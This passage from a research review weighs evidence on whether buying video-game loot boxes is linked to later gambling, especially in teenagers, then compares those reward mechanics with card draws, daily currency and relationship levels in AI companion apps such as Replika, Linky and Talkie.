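Students who spent more than €5 a month on loot boxes had 4.76 times the odds of problem gambling compared with students who didn't play games or hadn't come across loot boxes. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.55 to 8.88. The interval is wide because only 92 students spent that much. Fifteen of them were problem gamblers, compared with the two or three expected at the comparison group's rate.

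Spending €5 or less showed no link with problem gambling (odds ratio 0.98). Risk doesn't necessarily begin above €5, because the top group includes everyone from students who spent €6 to those who spent hundreds, and the heaviest spenders may account for the whole result. But the result for low spenders does suggest that an occasional draw or two is weak evidence of a gambling problem in a teenager. Time spent playing showed no clear link with problem gambling either.

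### Younger teenagers

There is much less evidence on players under 15. *Adolescent Problem Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing in Video Games* (Ide, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,615 fourteen-year-olds in Tokyo who played online games. Of the 57 counted as loot-box buyers, 23 (40%) had at least four of nine symptoms of problem gaming, such as being unable to control their gaming, compared with 15% of the other players (odds ratio 3.75).

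Ide and colleagues measured problem gaming, not problem gambling, so this result doesn't belong with the gambling surveys it often appears alongside. Their question about purchases asked whether the child had spent real money on items or rewards in games, which would include a costume bought at a fixed price. They found that fourteen-year-olds who pay for things in games are more likely to have trouble controlling their gaming, which would be unsurprising even if loot boxes didn't exist.

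A Danish national survey by Kristiansen and Severin measured gambling among online gamers aged 12 to 16. *Validation of the yRAFFLE* (Statton, Close and colleagues, 2025) reports that just under half of them had engaged with loot boxes, and that those who engaged more tended to have more severe gambling problems. This survey is the most relevant to the fourteen-year-old girl buying draws, and its results agree with the findings on older players.

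### What a correlation of 0.26 means

Two reviews have combined the surveys on gambling. *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing* (Garea, Drummond and colleagues) pooled 15 studies with 16,229 participants and found an average correlation of 0.26 between loot-box spending and gambling problems. *Loot boxes, problem gambling, and problem video gaming* (Spicer, Nicklin and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.27 in a largely overlapping set of studies. Squaring these correlations shows that loot-box spending and gambling problems share about 7% of their variation.

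The same link between loot boxes and problem gambling can look large or small depending on the statistic used. In Wardle and Zendle's survey, the odds ratio between buying loot boxes and being a problem gambler was 11. The same answers give a correlation of about 0.26, which means the two share about 7 per cent of their variance. More than half of the problem gamblers had bought loot boxes, but five out of six buyers were not problem gamblers. Loot-box buying is therefore a useful warning sign across a population but a poor way to identify which teenagers have a gambling problem.

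The results behind the average also varied widely. Garea and colleagues estimate that about 98% of this variation is due to differences between the studies rather than chance. Two studies, made up almost entirely of university students, found negative correlations. Only two of the 12 pooled papers, the Danish survey and the one by Zendle, Meyer and Over, studied adolescents. They supplied about 14% of the participants, and both found stronger links than the average. The average of 0.26 therefore mainly describes adults and may be too low for teenagers.

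For problem gaming, Spicer and colleagues report a higher correlation, 0.40, but it comes from only six surveys, and two large ones pull it upwards. Garea and colleagues used some of the same surveys and nearly the same number of people, about 3,400, but got 0.25 with a method that gives small studies more weight. Because two reasonable methods gave such different results, neither figure deserves much confidence. Problem gaming may also be a proxy for gambling problems. Drummond, Sauer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,049 people in New Zealand, Australia and the United States for *The relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming, psychological distress and spending on loot boxes*. According to Garea and colleagues, the link between excessive gaming and loot-box spending in that survey shrank once the analysis included problem gambling.

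### What young buyers want from the boxes

Zendle, Meyer and Over asked the 468 teenagers who had recently paid for loot boxes why they bought them, and classified 438 reasons from their written answers. The most common was to get an advantage in the game (22%), often just to keep up with friends. Next came getting particular items or completing a collection (19%). The fun or thrill of opening the box accounted for 16%, and one player said it "scratches my gambling itch". Another 15% were about how a character looked. Only four answers mentioned making money, a common motive for gambling.

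Most of these teenagers seem to have wanted what was in the box more than the experience of opening it. Some would presumably have been happy to buy the item outright. A few treated the draw as a bargain, and one described working out the odds first and generally buying only when they were better than even. But people don't always know why they keep doing something, and a player who says she wants a character may also be responding to the unpredictable schedule on which characters arrive.

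Statton and colleagues adapted the yRAFFLE, a questionnaire about motives for buying loot boxes, from an adult version and tested it on 506 English pupils, mostly aged 11 to 14. Pupils rated 23 possible reasons from 1 ("never") to 4 ("always"). "Enhancement" had the highest average (1.88), followed by making progress in the game and fear of missing out (both 1.65), reselling prizes (1.48), being bored or unable to stop (1.43), and social pressure (1.36). All of these averages are below 2 ("occasionally"), perhaps because pupils didn't have to be gamers to take part.

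"Enhancement" covers both wanting items that look nice, which a shop with fixed prices could satisfy, and the excitement of seeing what will be inside, which depends on not knowing in advance. The average can't show which of the two appeals more to an eleven-year-old.

Some reasons were also more strongly correlated with signs of gaming addiction than others. The correlation was 0.51 for boredom, escape and being unable to stop, and 0.24 for wanting to support a charity or the game's developer. This difference is plausible, although pupils who say they can't control their gaming would probably say the same about loot boxes. Statton and colleagues didn't measure spending, so their results don't show which of these pupils spent the most.

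### Weak links in China and a dispute about distress

In a survey of Chinese adults, Xiao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between loot-box spending and gambling problems, which could easily be chance. But they gave the gambling questionnaire only to the 87 respondents who had gambled in the past year. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.28, a range that includes the Western average. The result is weak evidence that the link is smaller in China, and Xiao and colleagues warn against using it to argue that there is no link.

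Xiao and colleagues' explanation for a smaller link is the type of gambling available in mainland China. Lotteries are the only legal commercial gambling there, and they are slow and old-fashioned compared with slot machines or online casinos. Loot boxes may appeal especially to people who like fast electronic gambling. The researchers also point out that most earlier surveys gave gambling questionnaires to people who never gamble. A few careless answers from non-gamblers could have made the link look stronger than it is.

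Studies also differ on whether loot-box buyers have worse mental health. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022) surveyed 2,728 people who had recently played games with loot boxes and found that spending on them was associated with problem gambling but not with mental wellbeing. *Surprisingly high prevalence rates of severe psychological distress* reports that buyers were 1.28 times as likely as non-buyers to be severely distressed, even after adjusting for gambling problems. The confidence interval ran from 1.05 to 1.54, so the difference may be very small. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns how much people spend and the second whether they buy at all.

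A 2025 reanalysis, *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress when normalized to disposable income*, used data from Etchells and colleagues and from another survey by Xiao and others. It measured spending as a share of the money people had left for non-essentials, and found that people who spent a larger share tended to be more distressed. This measure is sensible because someone who spends £20 out of £100 gives up more than someone who spends £40 out of £1,000. But a high share can reflect a low income as well as high spending, and being short of money is itself distressing, so the association alone can't show that loot boxes caused the distress.

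None of this work on distress examined children separately. The point about income probably applies even more to them, since a sum that an adult would hardly notice can be a month's pocket money for a child. Surveys that record only the amount spent may miss this difference.

### Card packs and randomness

Besides loot boxes, young people buy sealed "booster packs" of random cards for games such as Pokémon and Magic: The Gathering. Most of the cards are worth very little, but a rare one can sell for more than $100. Game companies have often compared loot boxes to these packs to argue that loot boxes need no special rules.

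Zendle, Walasek and colleagues (2021), in *Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs*, surveyed 726 adult card players, using much the same method as the first loot-box survey. Spending on packs in shops had no statistically significant link with gambling problems, and spending on packs from websites had a trivial one. A small survey can miss a real link, so they also tested whether they could rule out a correlation of 0.2 or more, a common threshold for practical importance. They could for both kinds of spending.

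The table compares the results, with eta-squared as a percentage.

| Players | Purchase | Random contents? | Variation shared with gambling problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Loot boxes | Yes | 5.4% |
| Adults | Other in-game items | No | 0.4% |
| Adults | Card packs from shops | Yes | 0.4% |
| Adults | Card packs from websites | Yes | 0.8% |
| Aged 16 to 18 | Loot boxes | Yes | 12.0% |
| Aged 16 to 18 | Other in-game items | No | 3.2% |

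Among adults, random card packs look much more like ordinary in-game purchases than like loot boxes in how strongly they are linked to gambling problems. This seriously weakens any claim that randomness alone explains the link between loot boxes and gambling problems. If unpredictable contents were enough to attract people with gambling problems, or to create such problems, card packs should show a similar link.

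Speed is one possible explanation. A card player has to go to a shop or wait for the post, while some games let a player buy and open thousands of dollars' worth of loot boxes in minutes. That would fit Clark and Zack's proposal that frequent rewards matter as well as variable ones. Loot boxes also come with lights and sounds that card packs don't have, and software can change the odds for each buyer. Zendle and colleagues suggest all three explanations, but their survey didn't test any of them.

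A weak link between spending and gambling problems may still exist among card players, although one as strong as the loot-box average looks unlikely. Only 18 of the players had gambling problems, and their median spending in shops was $33.75 a month, compared with $12.90 for players without any. Players can also trade cards or win them at tournaments, so spending may be a poorer measure of how involved they are. All of them were adults, so the survey can't show whether packs are equally harmless for a ten-year-old.

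Researchers could test the explanations using the video game Hearthstone, which sells digital card packs that work like loot boxes. They could ask the same people about their spending on Hearthstone packs and on paper ones. If only spending on the digital packs were linked to gambling problems, differences between the two groups of players could not explain the result. Zendle and colleagues didn't ask their card players about loot boxes.

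## Does buying loot boxes lead to later gambling?

One-time surveys of players can't distinguish between three explanations for the link between loot boxes and gambling problems. Follow-up studies can help, because each explanation predicts something different over time.

| Explanation | Non-gamblers who buy loot boxes | Gamblers who don't buy loot boxes | If loot boxes disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
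| Loot boxes lead to gambling | More likely than other non-gamblers to start gambling | No more likely than non-gamblers to start buying | Less gambling |
| Gamblers are drawn to loot boxes | No more likely to start gambling | More likely to start buying | No change in gambling |
| A shared trait, such as impulsiveness, drives both | More likely to start gambling | More likely to start buying | No change in gambling |

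More than one of these explanations can be true. *Loot boxes and problem gambling* (Spicer, Fullwood and colleagues, 2022) raises the possibility that loot boxes and gambling reinforce each other.

A shared trait, such as impulsivity, is the hardest explanation to rule out, particularly for children. Many of the games on a child's phone sell loot boxes, while casinos and betting sites are supposed to turn minors away. An impulsive child will therefore usually buy loot boxes before gambling, even if the boxes have no effect on later gambling. Research on drugs has the same problem. Spicer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of whether vaping leads to smoking, which concluded that publication bias and confounding limited the evidence from follow-up studies.

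Researchers can measure a trait and adjust for it. When Wardle and Zendle adjusted for impulsiveness, most of the link remained. Medical Xpress (2022) reports another survey in which the link with gambling remained after researchers adjusted for childhood neglect, depression and other known risk factors. These results make it less likely that a shared trait explains the whole link. But researchers can adjust only for what the questionnaire measured, and someone can enjoy games of chance without being impulsive or depressed.

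Spicer and colleagues asked 1,102 British adults who both gambled and bought loot boxes whether one had influenced them to start the other. Of the 377 who had bought loot boxes first, 19.6% thought the boxes had contributed to their decision to start gambling. Of the 696 who had gambled first, 20.1% thought gambling had influenced their decision to buy loot boxes. The reasons they gave most often were thrill-seeking, gambling coming to seem normal, and the addictive nature of both activities.

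About as many players say that loot boxes led them to gamble as say that gambling led them to loot boxes, and about four in five say neither. But people aren't very good at knowing why they took something up. The survey also left out everyone who had bought loot boxes but never gambled, so it can't show how many buyers go on to gamble. Among those who blamed loot boxes for their gambling, 82% had first bought one before they were 18, compared with 67% of the others who had bought loot boxes before they gambled. Spicer and colleagues took this as a sign that loot boxes had influenced players' gambling while they were still under age. But these percentages are based on when players first bought a loot box, and they may have started gambling years later.

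### Spanish schoolchildren

*Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder* (González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,213 pupils aged 11 to 17 at seven schools in the province of Valencia, in December 2020 and again in May 2021. About a quarter had bought a loot box in the year before the first survey, and roughly three-quarters of them had bought again by the second.

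Pupils who reported buying loot boxes at the first survey were 2.28 times as likely as other pupils to report online gambling at the second (95% confidence interval 1.80 to 2.89). This is weaker evidence that loot boxes lead to gambling than it may seem, because the analysis almost certainly includes pupils who already gambled. It covers 1,955 pupils, compared with 1,988 in the matching analysis of the first survey. Removing the 235 pupils in the whole sample who had gambled online in the year before the first survey would have left a much smaller group.

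Loot box buyers were already 2.87 times as likely to gamble as non-buyers when the study began. The smaller ratio of 2.28 six months later could simply be that original difference persisting.

A rough calculation shows how easily that could happen. The figures from the first survey imply that about 22% of buyers and 8% of non-buyers were already gambling. Suppose that loot boxes have no effect, and that in each group 80% of the gamblers continue and 3% of the non-gamblers start. At the second survey, about 20% of buyers and 9% of non-buyers would then be gambling, a ratio of about 2.2. The 80% and 3% are invented, but they give roughly the right number of gamblers overall and almost reproduce the published result.

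The wording of the questions may add to the problem. For the second survey, González-Cabrera and colleagues shortened the loot-box question to cover the past six months, but they don't describe a similar change to the gambling question, which covered the past twelve months. If the gambling question stayed the same, a pupil who gambled in September 2020 and never again would count as a later gambler.

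The estimate for gambling disorder is weaker still. Buyers had four times the risk of scoring above the questionnaire's threshold at the second survey, with a confidence interval from 1.53 to 10.41. Only 25 pupils in the study scored that high, and the analysis seems to cover only the 226 pupils who gambled. For boys the ratio was 2.32, which could easily be chance. For girls it was 10.74, with an interval from 2.35 to 48.96, but only nine girls scored above the threshold. González-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that girls might develop problems faster once they start, as some research on other addictions has found. They also advise caution, and with so few cases the difference between boys and girls may be chance.

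One of their results counts against a lasting effect. Among pupils who gambled, those who had bought loot boxes before the first survey but not since had an average gambling-problem score of 0.71, compared with 1.58 for pupils who had never reported buying any and 6.57 for those who reported buying them at both surveys. If loot boxes had left players with a lasting tendency to gamble too much, former buyers should have scored higher than pupils who never bought. There were only 14 former buyers, so this is a hint at most.

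González-Cabrera and colleagues didn't account for impulsiveness or similar traits, and they didn't check whether gamblers were more likely to start buying loot boxes. They conclude that buying is related to gambling six months later and that the link with disorder needs more research. They could run a much better test on the same data by dropping the pupils who had already gambled by December 2020 and counting how many of the rest had started by May.

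### Belgian adolescents, and the part that attitudes play

A 2025 study by Eva Grosemans and colleagues at KU Leuven and Ghent University dealt with earlier gambling more carefully. According to the publisher's summary, *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements*, 2,289 Belgians aged 10 to 17 answered the first survey in the winter of 2021–22, and 561 of them answered the second a year later.

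The analysis used a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts a teenager's gambling at the second survey from their gambling and their use of gambling-like elements in games at the first. Because the model accounts for earlier gambling, it links these elements to later gambling only if teenagers who used them more went on to gamble more than their earlier gambling would predict. The model also predicts later use of gambling-like elements from earlier gambling.

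In a study of teenagers, using gambling-like elements in video games predicted later gambling, but gambling didn't predict later use of those elements. Rozane De Cock, one of the researchers, described this result to Belga News Agency in *Study suggests gambling in video games leads to increased gambling among teenagers*.

This is the best evidence from minors that something in games comes before gambling. The evidence that gambling doesn't lead adolescents to use gambling-like elements is weaker than it sounds, because three-quarters of the adolescents, and 88.5% of the boys, already used them at the first survey. That left few gamblers who could take them up. The model also doesn't rule out a shared trait that leads to both. A boy who loves risk may watch casino streams at thirteen and buy scratch cards at fourteen just because he is older, and adjusting for how much he gambled at thirteen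 won't remove that effect.

The study also wasn't mainly about buying loot boxes. De Cock, Grosemans and colleagues (2025), in *Online Gaming and Gambling*, list the seven activities that a later survey in the same project counted as simulated gambling:

- opening free loot boxes
- paying for loot boxes
- selling items from loot boxes
- buying items in social casino games, which imitate casino gambling without cash prizes
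- watching videos of other people opening loot boxes
- watching gambling videos
- spinning prize wheels

The follow-up study gave a score of 1 to any teenager who had taken part in at least one of the listed activities in the past year, so a girl who watched one video could count the same as a girl who bought draws every week. The researchers acknowledge that this may overstate how involved the teenagers were. In an analysis of the first survey, Grosemans, De Cock and colleagues (2024) found that watching gambling streams, spinning prize wheels and spending money in social casino games predicted gambling. Loot boxes contributed to the prediction as part of the wider group of activities. The effect over time might therefore come mostly from casino-style games and streams.

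Gambling was also a broad category. At the second survey, 60.3% of the adolescents had gambled in the past year, and scratch cards were the most popular form, at about 37%. A fifteen-year-old who buys a scratch card is breaking a rule meant to protect her, but buying one is far from problem gambling. Bart Soenens, another of the researchers, concedes that the effects may look modest, but says they are in line with other studies that use this method.

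The team also asked how games might lead to gambling, and its explanation involves beliefs more than reinforcement schedules. Its surveys measured teenagers' attitudes with statements such as "Monetary gambling is a good way to make money", and asked how strongly they intended to gamble once they were old enough. Attitudes and intentions accounted for a significant part of the link between gambling-like elements and later gambling. According to this explanation, a teenager who sees streamers cheer over prize wheels comes to think of gambling as fun and normal, plans to try it, and later gambles.

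This explanation is plausible, and it is close to what some of the British players wrote about their own gambling. But the evidence for the sequence is limited. Showing that exposure came first, then a change of attitude, then gambling would take at least three surveys, and this study had two. If the explanation is right, watching a friend open loot boxes could matter as much as buying them, and the exact odds of a prize might matter little.

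The Spanish and Belgian studies both relied on teenagers' own reports. Hibai González, a media researcher at the University of Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025) that teenagers may hide or exaggerate their gambling, depending on what their friends find acceptable. Those who exaggerate both their loot-box purchases and their gambling would make the link look stronger than it is. Losing three-quarters of the first Belgian sample could have made the link look either stronger or weaker.

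### Young adults in two studies

Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future*, designed their study around people who didn't yet gamble. They recruited 415 non-gamblers and 221 gamblers, all video game players aged 18 to 26, and questioned them again six months later.

Among the non-gamblers, those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to start gambling and spent more on it. The same was true of those who scored higher on the Risky Loot Box Index, a five-question scale with statements such as "Once I open a Loot Box, I often feel compelled to open another". Spending on direct purchases, where players know what they are buying, didn't predict either outcome. Brooks and Clark corrected for the number of tests they ran, according to their published abstract, so direct purchases may have shown some link before the correction.

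They also found signs of movement in the opposite direction, from gambling to loot boxes. Among people who didn't use loot boxes, those with more mistaken beliefs about gambling, such as thinking they could influence chance, later spent more on loot boxes. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits an earlier follow-up study by David Zendle, which Spicer and colleagues cite as evidence that gambling leads to loot boxes. If people do move in both directions, either a shared trait or two separate effects could explain it.

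In *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) repeated the study with people aged 19 to 25 in British Columbia, where the legal gambling age is 19. They recruited mainly through Reddit and had to exclude 60% of the 317 respondents who completed the first survey. Sixty of those excluded were probably bots, because they named a recruitment website that the study hadn't used. The exclusions left 83 non-gamblers. Only 54 of them came back after six months, and seven of those had started gambling.

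Seven people are far too few to show what makes someone start gambling. The original study had aimed for 392 people in each group. In the replication, the odds of starting to gamble rose by a factor of 1.31 for each doubling of loot-box spending, so someone who had spent $80 would have about 2.2 times the odds of someone who had spent $10. But the p-value was 0.118, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in eight.

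The results were clearer for the amount people spent on gambling. The table shows both outcomes for non-gamblers. The estimates for each kind of purchase are adjusted for the other, and the spending results are converted to percentages. Palmer and colleagues used 98.75% confidence intervals, which are wider than usual, because they ran four tests.

| Each doubling of spending on | Odds of starting to gamble | Later spending on gambling |
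|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes | × 1.31 (0.90 to 2.20) | +36% (+3% to +78%) |
| Direct purchases | × 0.90 (0.53 to 1.46) | +3% (−25% to +42%) |

Palmer and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with earlier estimates. It gave an odds ratio of 1.27 for starting to gamble and a Bayes factor of 7.46, meaning that the data fitted a link about seven times better than no link. They count this as a successful replication, but the analysis took its starting estimates from Brooks and Clark's data, so it isn't independent of the study it was meant to check. A news item from the university's Centre for Brain Health omits this and quotes Palmer as saying that heavier spenders were "significantly more likely" to begin gambling. The link was not significant in the ordinary test, which doesn't use the first study's data.

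Among gamblers and non-gamblers combined, the people who dropped out had typically spent twice as much on loot boxes as those who stayed (a median of $100, compared with $50) and more than twice as much on direct purchases. Heavier spenders, who matter most for any question about harm, were therefore more likely to be missing. It is hard to guess whether including them would have strengthened or weakened the link.

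Palmer and colleagues' measure of "starting to gamble" could include people who had gambled before. They asked, "Do you currently gamble?", so someone who had gambled at 19 and stopped could truthfully answer no, then start again. The question also didn't specify real money. Neither study tested whether anyone developed a gambling problem, which Palmer and colleagues say would probably need a longer follow-up.

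### What the comparison with direct purchases can show

Players who spend a lot on loot boxes differ from other players in many ways. They may have more money, play more, care more about winning, or be more willing to pay for virtual items. Most of these differences would also lead them to buy more items at fixed prices. If such differences explained later gambling, fixed-price purchases should predict it about as well as loot box purchases do.

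This makes direct purchases, such as costumes sold at a fixed price, the best available comparison for isolating the effect of randomness. The same person often buys both these and loot boxes, with the same card and in the same game. When Palmer and colleagues looked at direct purchases alone in the replication, people who spent twice as much on them later spent about 32% more on gambling. This difference fell to 3% once the researchers accounted for loot-box spending. People who make direct purchases seem to spend more on gambling later, but apparently because many of them also buy loot boxes.

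The replication is too small to show convincingly by itself that loot boxes have a larger effect on gambling spending than direct purchases do. On the scale that Palmer and colleagues used, the effect was 0.44 for loot boxes and 0.04 for direct purchases, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.18. People who spend more on one tend to spend more on the other, which makes the two effects harder to separate, so the standard error of the difference is at least √(0.15² + 0.18²), or about 0.23. The difference of 0.40 is therefore at most 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about two. Finding that only the loot-box effect was significant doesn't show that the two effects differ. The evidence for a difference must come mostly from the larger first study.

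Errors in people's memories could also distort the comparison. Clark told the Centre for Brain Health that people have a lot of difficulty reporting their spending accurately. If players remember loot boxes better than routine purchases because opening one stands out more, the figures for direct purchases would contain more errors. Direct purchases would then look less related to gambling than they are, and some of their association with gambling would be wrongly attributed to loot boxes.

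The comparison can account for a shared trait such as a general willingness to spend, but not for a liking for chance itself. Someone who enjoys uncertain outcomes will choose the random box over the fixed-price costume, and will be more likely to try a casino later. Loot box purchases would then predict gambling and direct purchases wouldn't, as Brooks and Clark found, even if nobody's liking for gambling had changed. Their result is good evidence that randomness contributes to the link, but much weaker evidence that random rewards turn people into gamblers.

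### Experiments, removals and bans

To test whether loot boxes cause gambling, researchers would have to change who encounters them and see whether gambling changes too. Palmer and colleagues call for such experiments and cite one by D'Amico and colleagues, who found that short exposure to gambling-like rewards in a game had no effect on how much risk players took afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that a few loot boxes immediately make people take more risks, but it is much less informative about the effects of years of buying, or about slow changes in attitudes like those in the Belgian study.

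A 2026 randomised trial tested a self-control intervention for people with problematic loot-box use. Such a trial can show whether treatment helps, but it isn't well suited to showing whether loot boxes cause gambling, because self-control training could reduce gambling directly, regardless of its effect on loot-box purchases.

The mobile game Brawl Stars removed its loot boxes, and researchers have since studied what its players thought of the change. But players can welcome the change without gambling any less. Removing loot boxes from one game is also a weak test of their effect on gambling, because players who miss them can find them in another game.

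A national ban should be a better test. Belgium restricted paid loot boxes in 2018. If buying them leads to gambling, Belgians who grew up after the ban should gamble less than earlier Belgians did, after allowing for changes in neighbouring countries over the same years. But this comparison only works if the ban stopped people buying loot boxes. De Cock and colleagues cite research showing that paid loot boxes remained widely available in the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium. Players also got round the restrictions by using virtual private networks, which hide the country they are in, or by buying game currency from other websites. Teenagers could find instructions in online videos. So if gambling in Belgium hasn't fallen, that may be because loot boxes don't cause it or because young Belgians kept buying them.

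A game company could run a much cleaner test by randomly splitting adult players into two groups. It could sell a new character to one group by random draw and to the other at a fixed price equal to the average cost of drawing it. A liking for chance would then be equally common in both groups, so any difference in later gambling would come from how the company sold the character. If 11% of non-gamblers started gambling within six months, about the rate Brooks and Clark saw, and random draws raised this to 14%, the company would need roughly 1,900 non-gamblers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large mobile games have millions of players, whereas Palmer and colleagues had 54 non-gamblers at the end of their study.

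## Random draws, gifts and levels in companion apps

Loot-box research can help predict how companion apps affect young users only if the apps give out rewards in a similar way. The most detailed description of those rewards comes from *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit led from Trinity College Dublin that examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

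The researchers began with a list of more than 130 apps, kept those that focus on simulating a relationship and let users customise a character, and chose the five with the most users. For each app, one researcher followed a script and recorded the screen while signing up, while trying everything available for free, and after buying some in-app currency and a subscription. The researcher also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see which notifications arrived. Two team members independently annotated the recordings made after sign-up, then compared notes. They were looking mainly for dark patterns, and recorded 276. Dark patterns are designs that steer users in ways that benefit the company at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended this.

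That number describes how the apps are designed, not how they affect users. The same team's later briefing, AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), says it is difficult to confirm how far these designs succeed in manipulating users. The walk-throughs were short and date from November 2025. Someone who has used Replika for a year may get quite different rewards than a new user does. The five apps don't include Character.AI or Talkie, two of the best-known companion apps.

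The table sorts the main rewards by reinforcement schedule. Rauh and colleagues didn't classify them this way, so the last column is inferred from how each reward works.

| Reward | Apps | What the user has to do | Closest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card draws | Linky, Talkie | Pay for a draw | Random-ratio, unless there is a pity timer |
| Slot-machine games | Linky | Play a round | Random-ratio |
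| Daily currency | Replika, Linky, Paradot | Open the app once that day | Fixed-interval |
| Experience points | Replika | Send a message | Continuous reinforcement |
| Relationship levels | Replika, Linky, Paradot | Build up enough activity | Roughly fixed-ratio |
| Unprompted messages | Linky, Character.AI and others | Nothing | None |

### Card draws and slot machines

Rauh and colleagues describe random draws in only one of the five apps, Linky. Its users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity, and a "game centre" offers slot-machine mini-games. Users can buy the currency with real money, so the draws differ from loot boxes only in that Linky isn't a video game.

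Rauh and colleagues give no odds or prices for the draws and don't mention a guarantee, so readers can't work out what a rare card costs on average, as players can for a hero in Genshin Impact. They also don't report whether the slot machines take or pay out currency. This matters because a slot machine that takes purchased currency is much closer to gambling than one that is free to play and pays nothing. The annotators disagreed about whether the lack of warnings on features such as the card draws counted as a dark pattern.

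Talkie, an app that the Chinese company MiniMax launched in 2023, has a similar system. A 2024 report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, published in translation by KrASIA, describes a paid gacha system for companion "cards". It also quotes a product manager at another technology firm who called Talkie a "companion game" rather than an AI app. Dataconomy's software directory entry *Talkie* (2026) adds that users can collect and trade the cards. The entry doesn't mention selling them for money, which would make Talkie's draws resemble the tradable weapon cases in Counter-Strike.

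Some of Talkie's draws seem to arrive as presents. A reviewer on the website Product Hunt, using the name Indrid Cold, complained about a fault in opening the free gachas that characters send. The reviewer could still open them from a separate tab, but wrote that "it's not the same experience". This is only one review, and it doesn't explain what prompts a character to send a draw, but it describes the closest combination of the two things that critics compare, a random prize that comes as a gift from a chatbot the user is fond of. In Zendle, Meyer and Over's survey of teenagers, the link between loot boxes and gambling problems was slightly stronger when games gave away free boxes alongside paid ones.

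Talkie's odds don't appear to be publicly documented, and neither KrASIA's report nor the directory entry mentions a guarantee. The same is true of Xingye, Talkie's sister app in China. The companies may show the odds inside the apps, as HoYoverse does in Genshin Impact's menus, but until someone records them, outsiders can't tell whether the draws follow a pure random-ratio schedule or include a pity timer.

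Paid pictures are a less obvious kind of random purchase. Several companion apps generate images of the character, often for a fee, and Rauh and colleagues found that the results looked worse than the images the apps displayed. One picture from Nomi had a badly formed hand. If an app charges for each picture, a user may have to pay several times to get a good one, without knowing which attempt will succeed. The reward schedule is much like that of a card draw, although the unpredictability comes from the software's limits and not from odds a designer chose.

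Most of what these apps sell isn't random. Replika charges fixed amounts of its currencies for clothes, furniture and personality traits, and the main product in all five apps is a subscription. In the surveys of players, purchases with known contents had a much weaker link with gambling problems than loot boxes did.

### How much Talkie earns from in-app purchases

KrASIA reports that Talkie relies mainly on subscriptions and in-app purchases. MiniMax reported a different revenue mix in a filing before its January 2026 listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The table shows each source's share of the combined revenue of Talkie and Xingye, calculated from the company's dollar figures.

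| Source of revenue | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 0% | 75% | 60% |
| Subscriptions | 78% | 20% | 35% |
| In-app top-ups | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| Total | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |

Top-ups are payments for credits, which users spend on virtual items of all kinds. If users pay for draws with these credits, draws brought in at most $958,000 in the first nine months of 2025. Talkie has a gacha system, but its business model is clearly different from that of a gacha game such as Genshin Impact.

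Some users could still be spending too much. About a thousand people spending $100 a month each would account for the whole $958,000. Across all MiniMax's consumer products, paying users amounted to only about 3% of the average number of monthly users in 2024 and about 6% in the first nine months of 2025.

Advertising also gives a company a reason to offer draws that hardly anyone buys, because a free draw can bring users back to the app, where they see more adverts. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advert every time the user opens a chat, so its revenue can closely follow use. A teenager with no money to spend mostly loses time to such an app, and the loot-box surveys weren't designed to measure that.

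MiniMax now depends less on Talkie. The two companion apps made up 64% of its revenue in 2024 and 35% in the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2026, according to TechNode, services for businesses and developers brought in 63% of revenue.

### Daily currency and unprompted messages

Replika, Linky and Paradot give users some currency the first time they open the app each day. This is close to a one-day fixed-interval schedule. Opening the app again the same day earns no more, so the reward can explain why someone comes back every day but not why they stay all evening. The reward is also predictable, at least in its timing.

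The placement of a daily reward may matter more than its schedule. Linky puts its daily currency on the subscription screen, so users are likely to see the subscription offer each time they collect it. If the same currency can be spent on card draws, the predictable reward also lets users play for a random one, much as free currency does in Genshin Impact. Linky and Paradot also reward users for turning on notifications, which let the app contact them when they aren't using it.

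Linky uses that permission heavily. It sent the tester, who had registered as a man looking to chat with women, dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. The tester often couldn't tell whether a person or an AI character had written them, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Other apps are less insistent. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic, tested three chatbots over six weeks with the European consumer organisation BEUC. Character.AI sent the clinic reminder emails and follow-up messages after periods of inactivity.

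Unprompted messages fit the theory badly, though they look like the best example of unpredictable affection. A message that arrives whatever the user does isn't a reward for doing anything. Some messages are sent because the user has been away, so if they reinforced anything, it would be staying away. All five apps in the Dublin audit nudged users to return regularly, for instance by having the character express worry when they had been away.

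Notifications probably work more as reminders than as unpredictable rewards. The boy waiting for another warm message is on something close to a variable-interval schedule only if he has to open the app to find out whether one has come. With notifications on, he knows when a message arrives and gains nothing by checking in between. He may check anyway, and a notification may start a conversation that lasts an hour, but then the rewards that keep him there are in the conversation.

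### Relationship levels and pity timers

Linky, Paradot and Replika each assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. Certain activities raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". In Replika, the DIGILAW testers found that every message earned experience points, and that longer and bolder messages earned more. The points are continuous reinforcement. The levels are closer to a fixed-ratio schedule, although the number of messages needed varies with what the user writes. Unlike a card draw, this system also rewards users for writing at length and taking risks in what they say.

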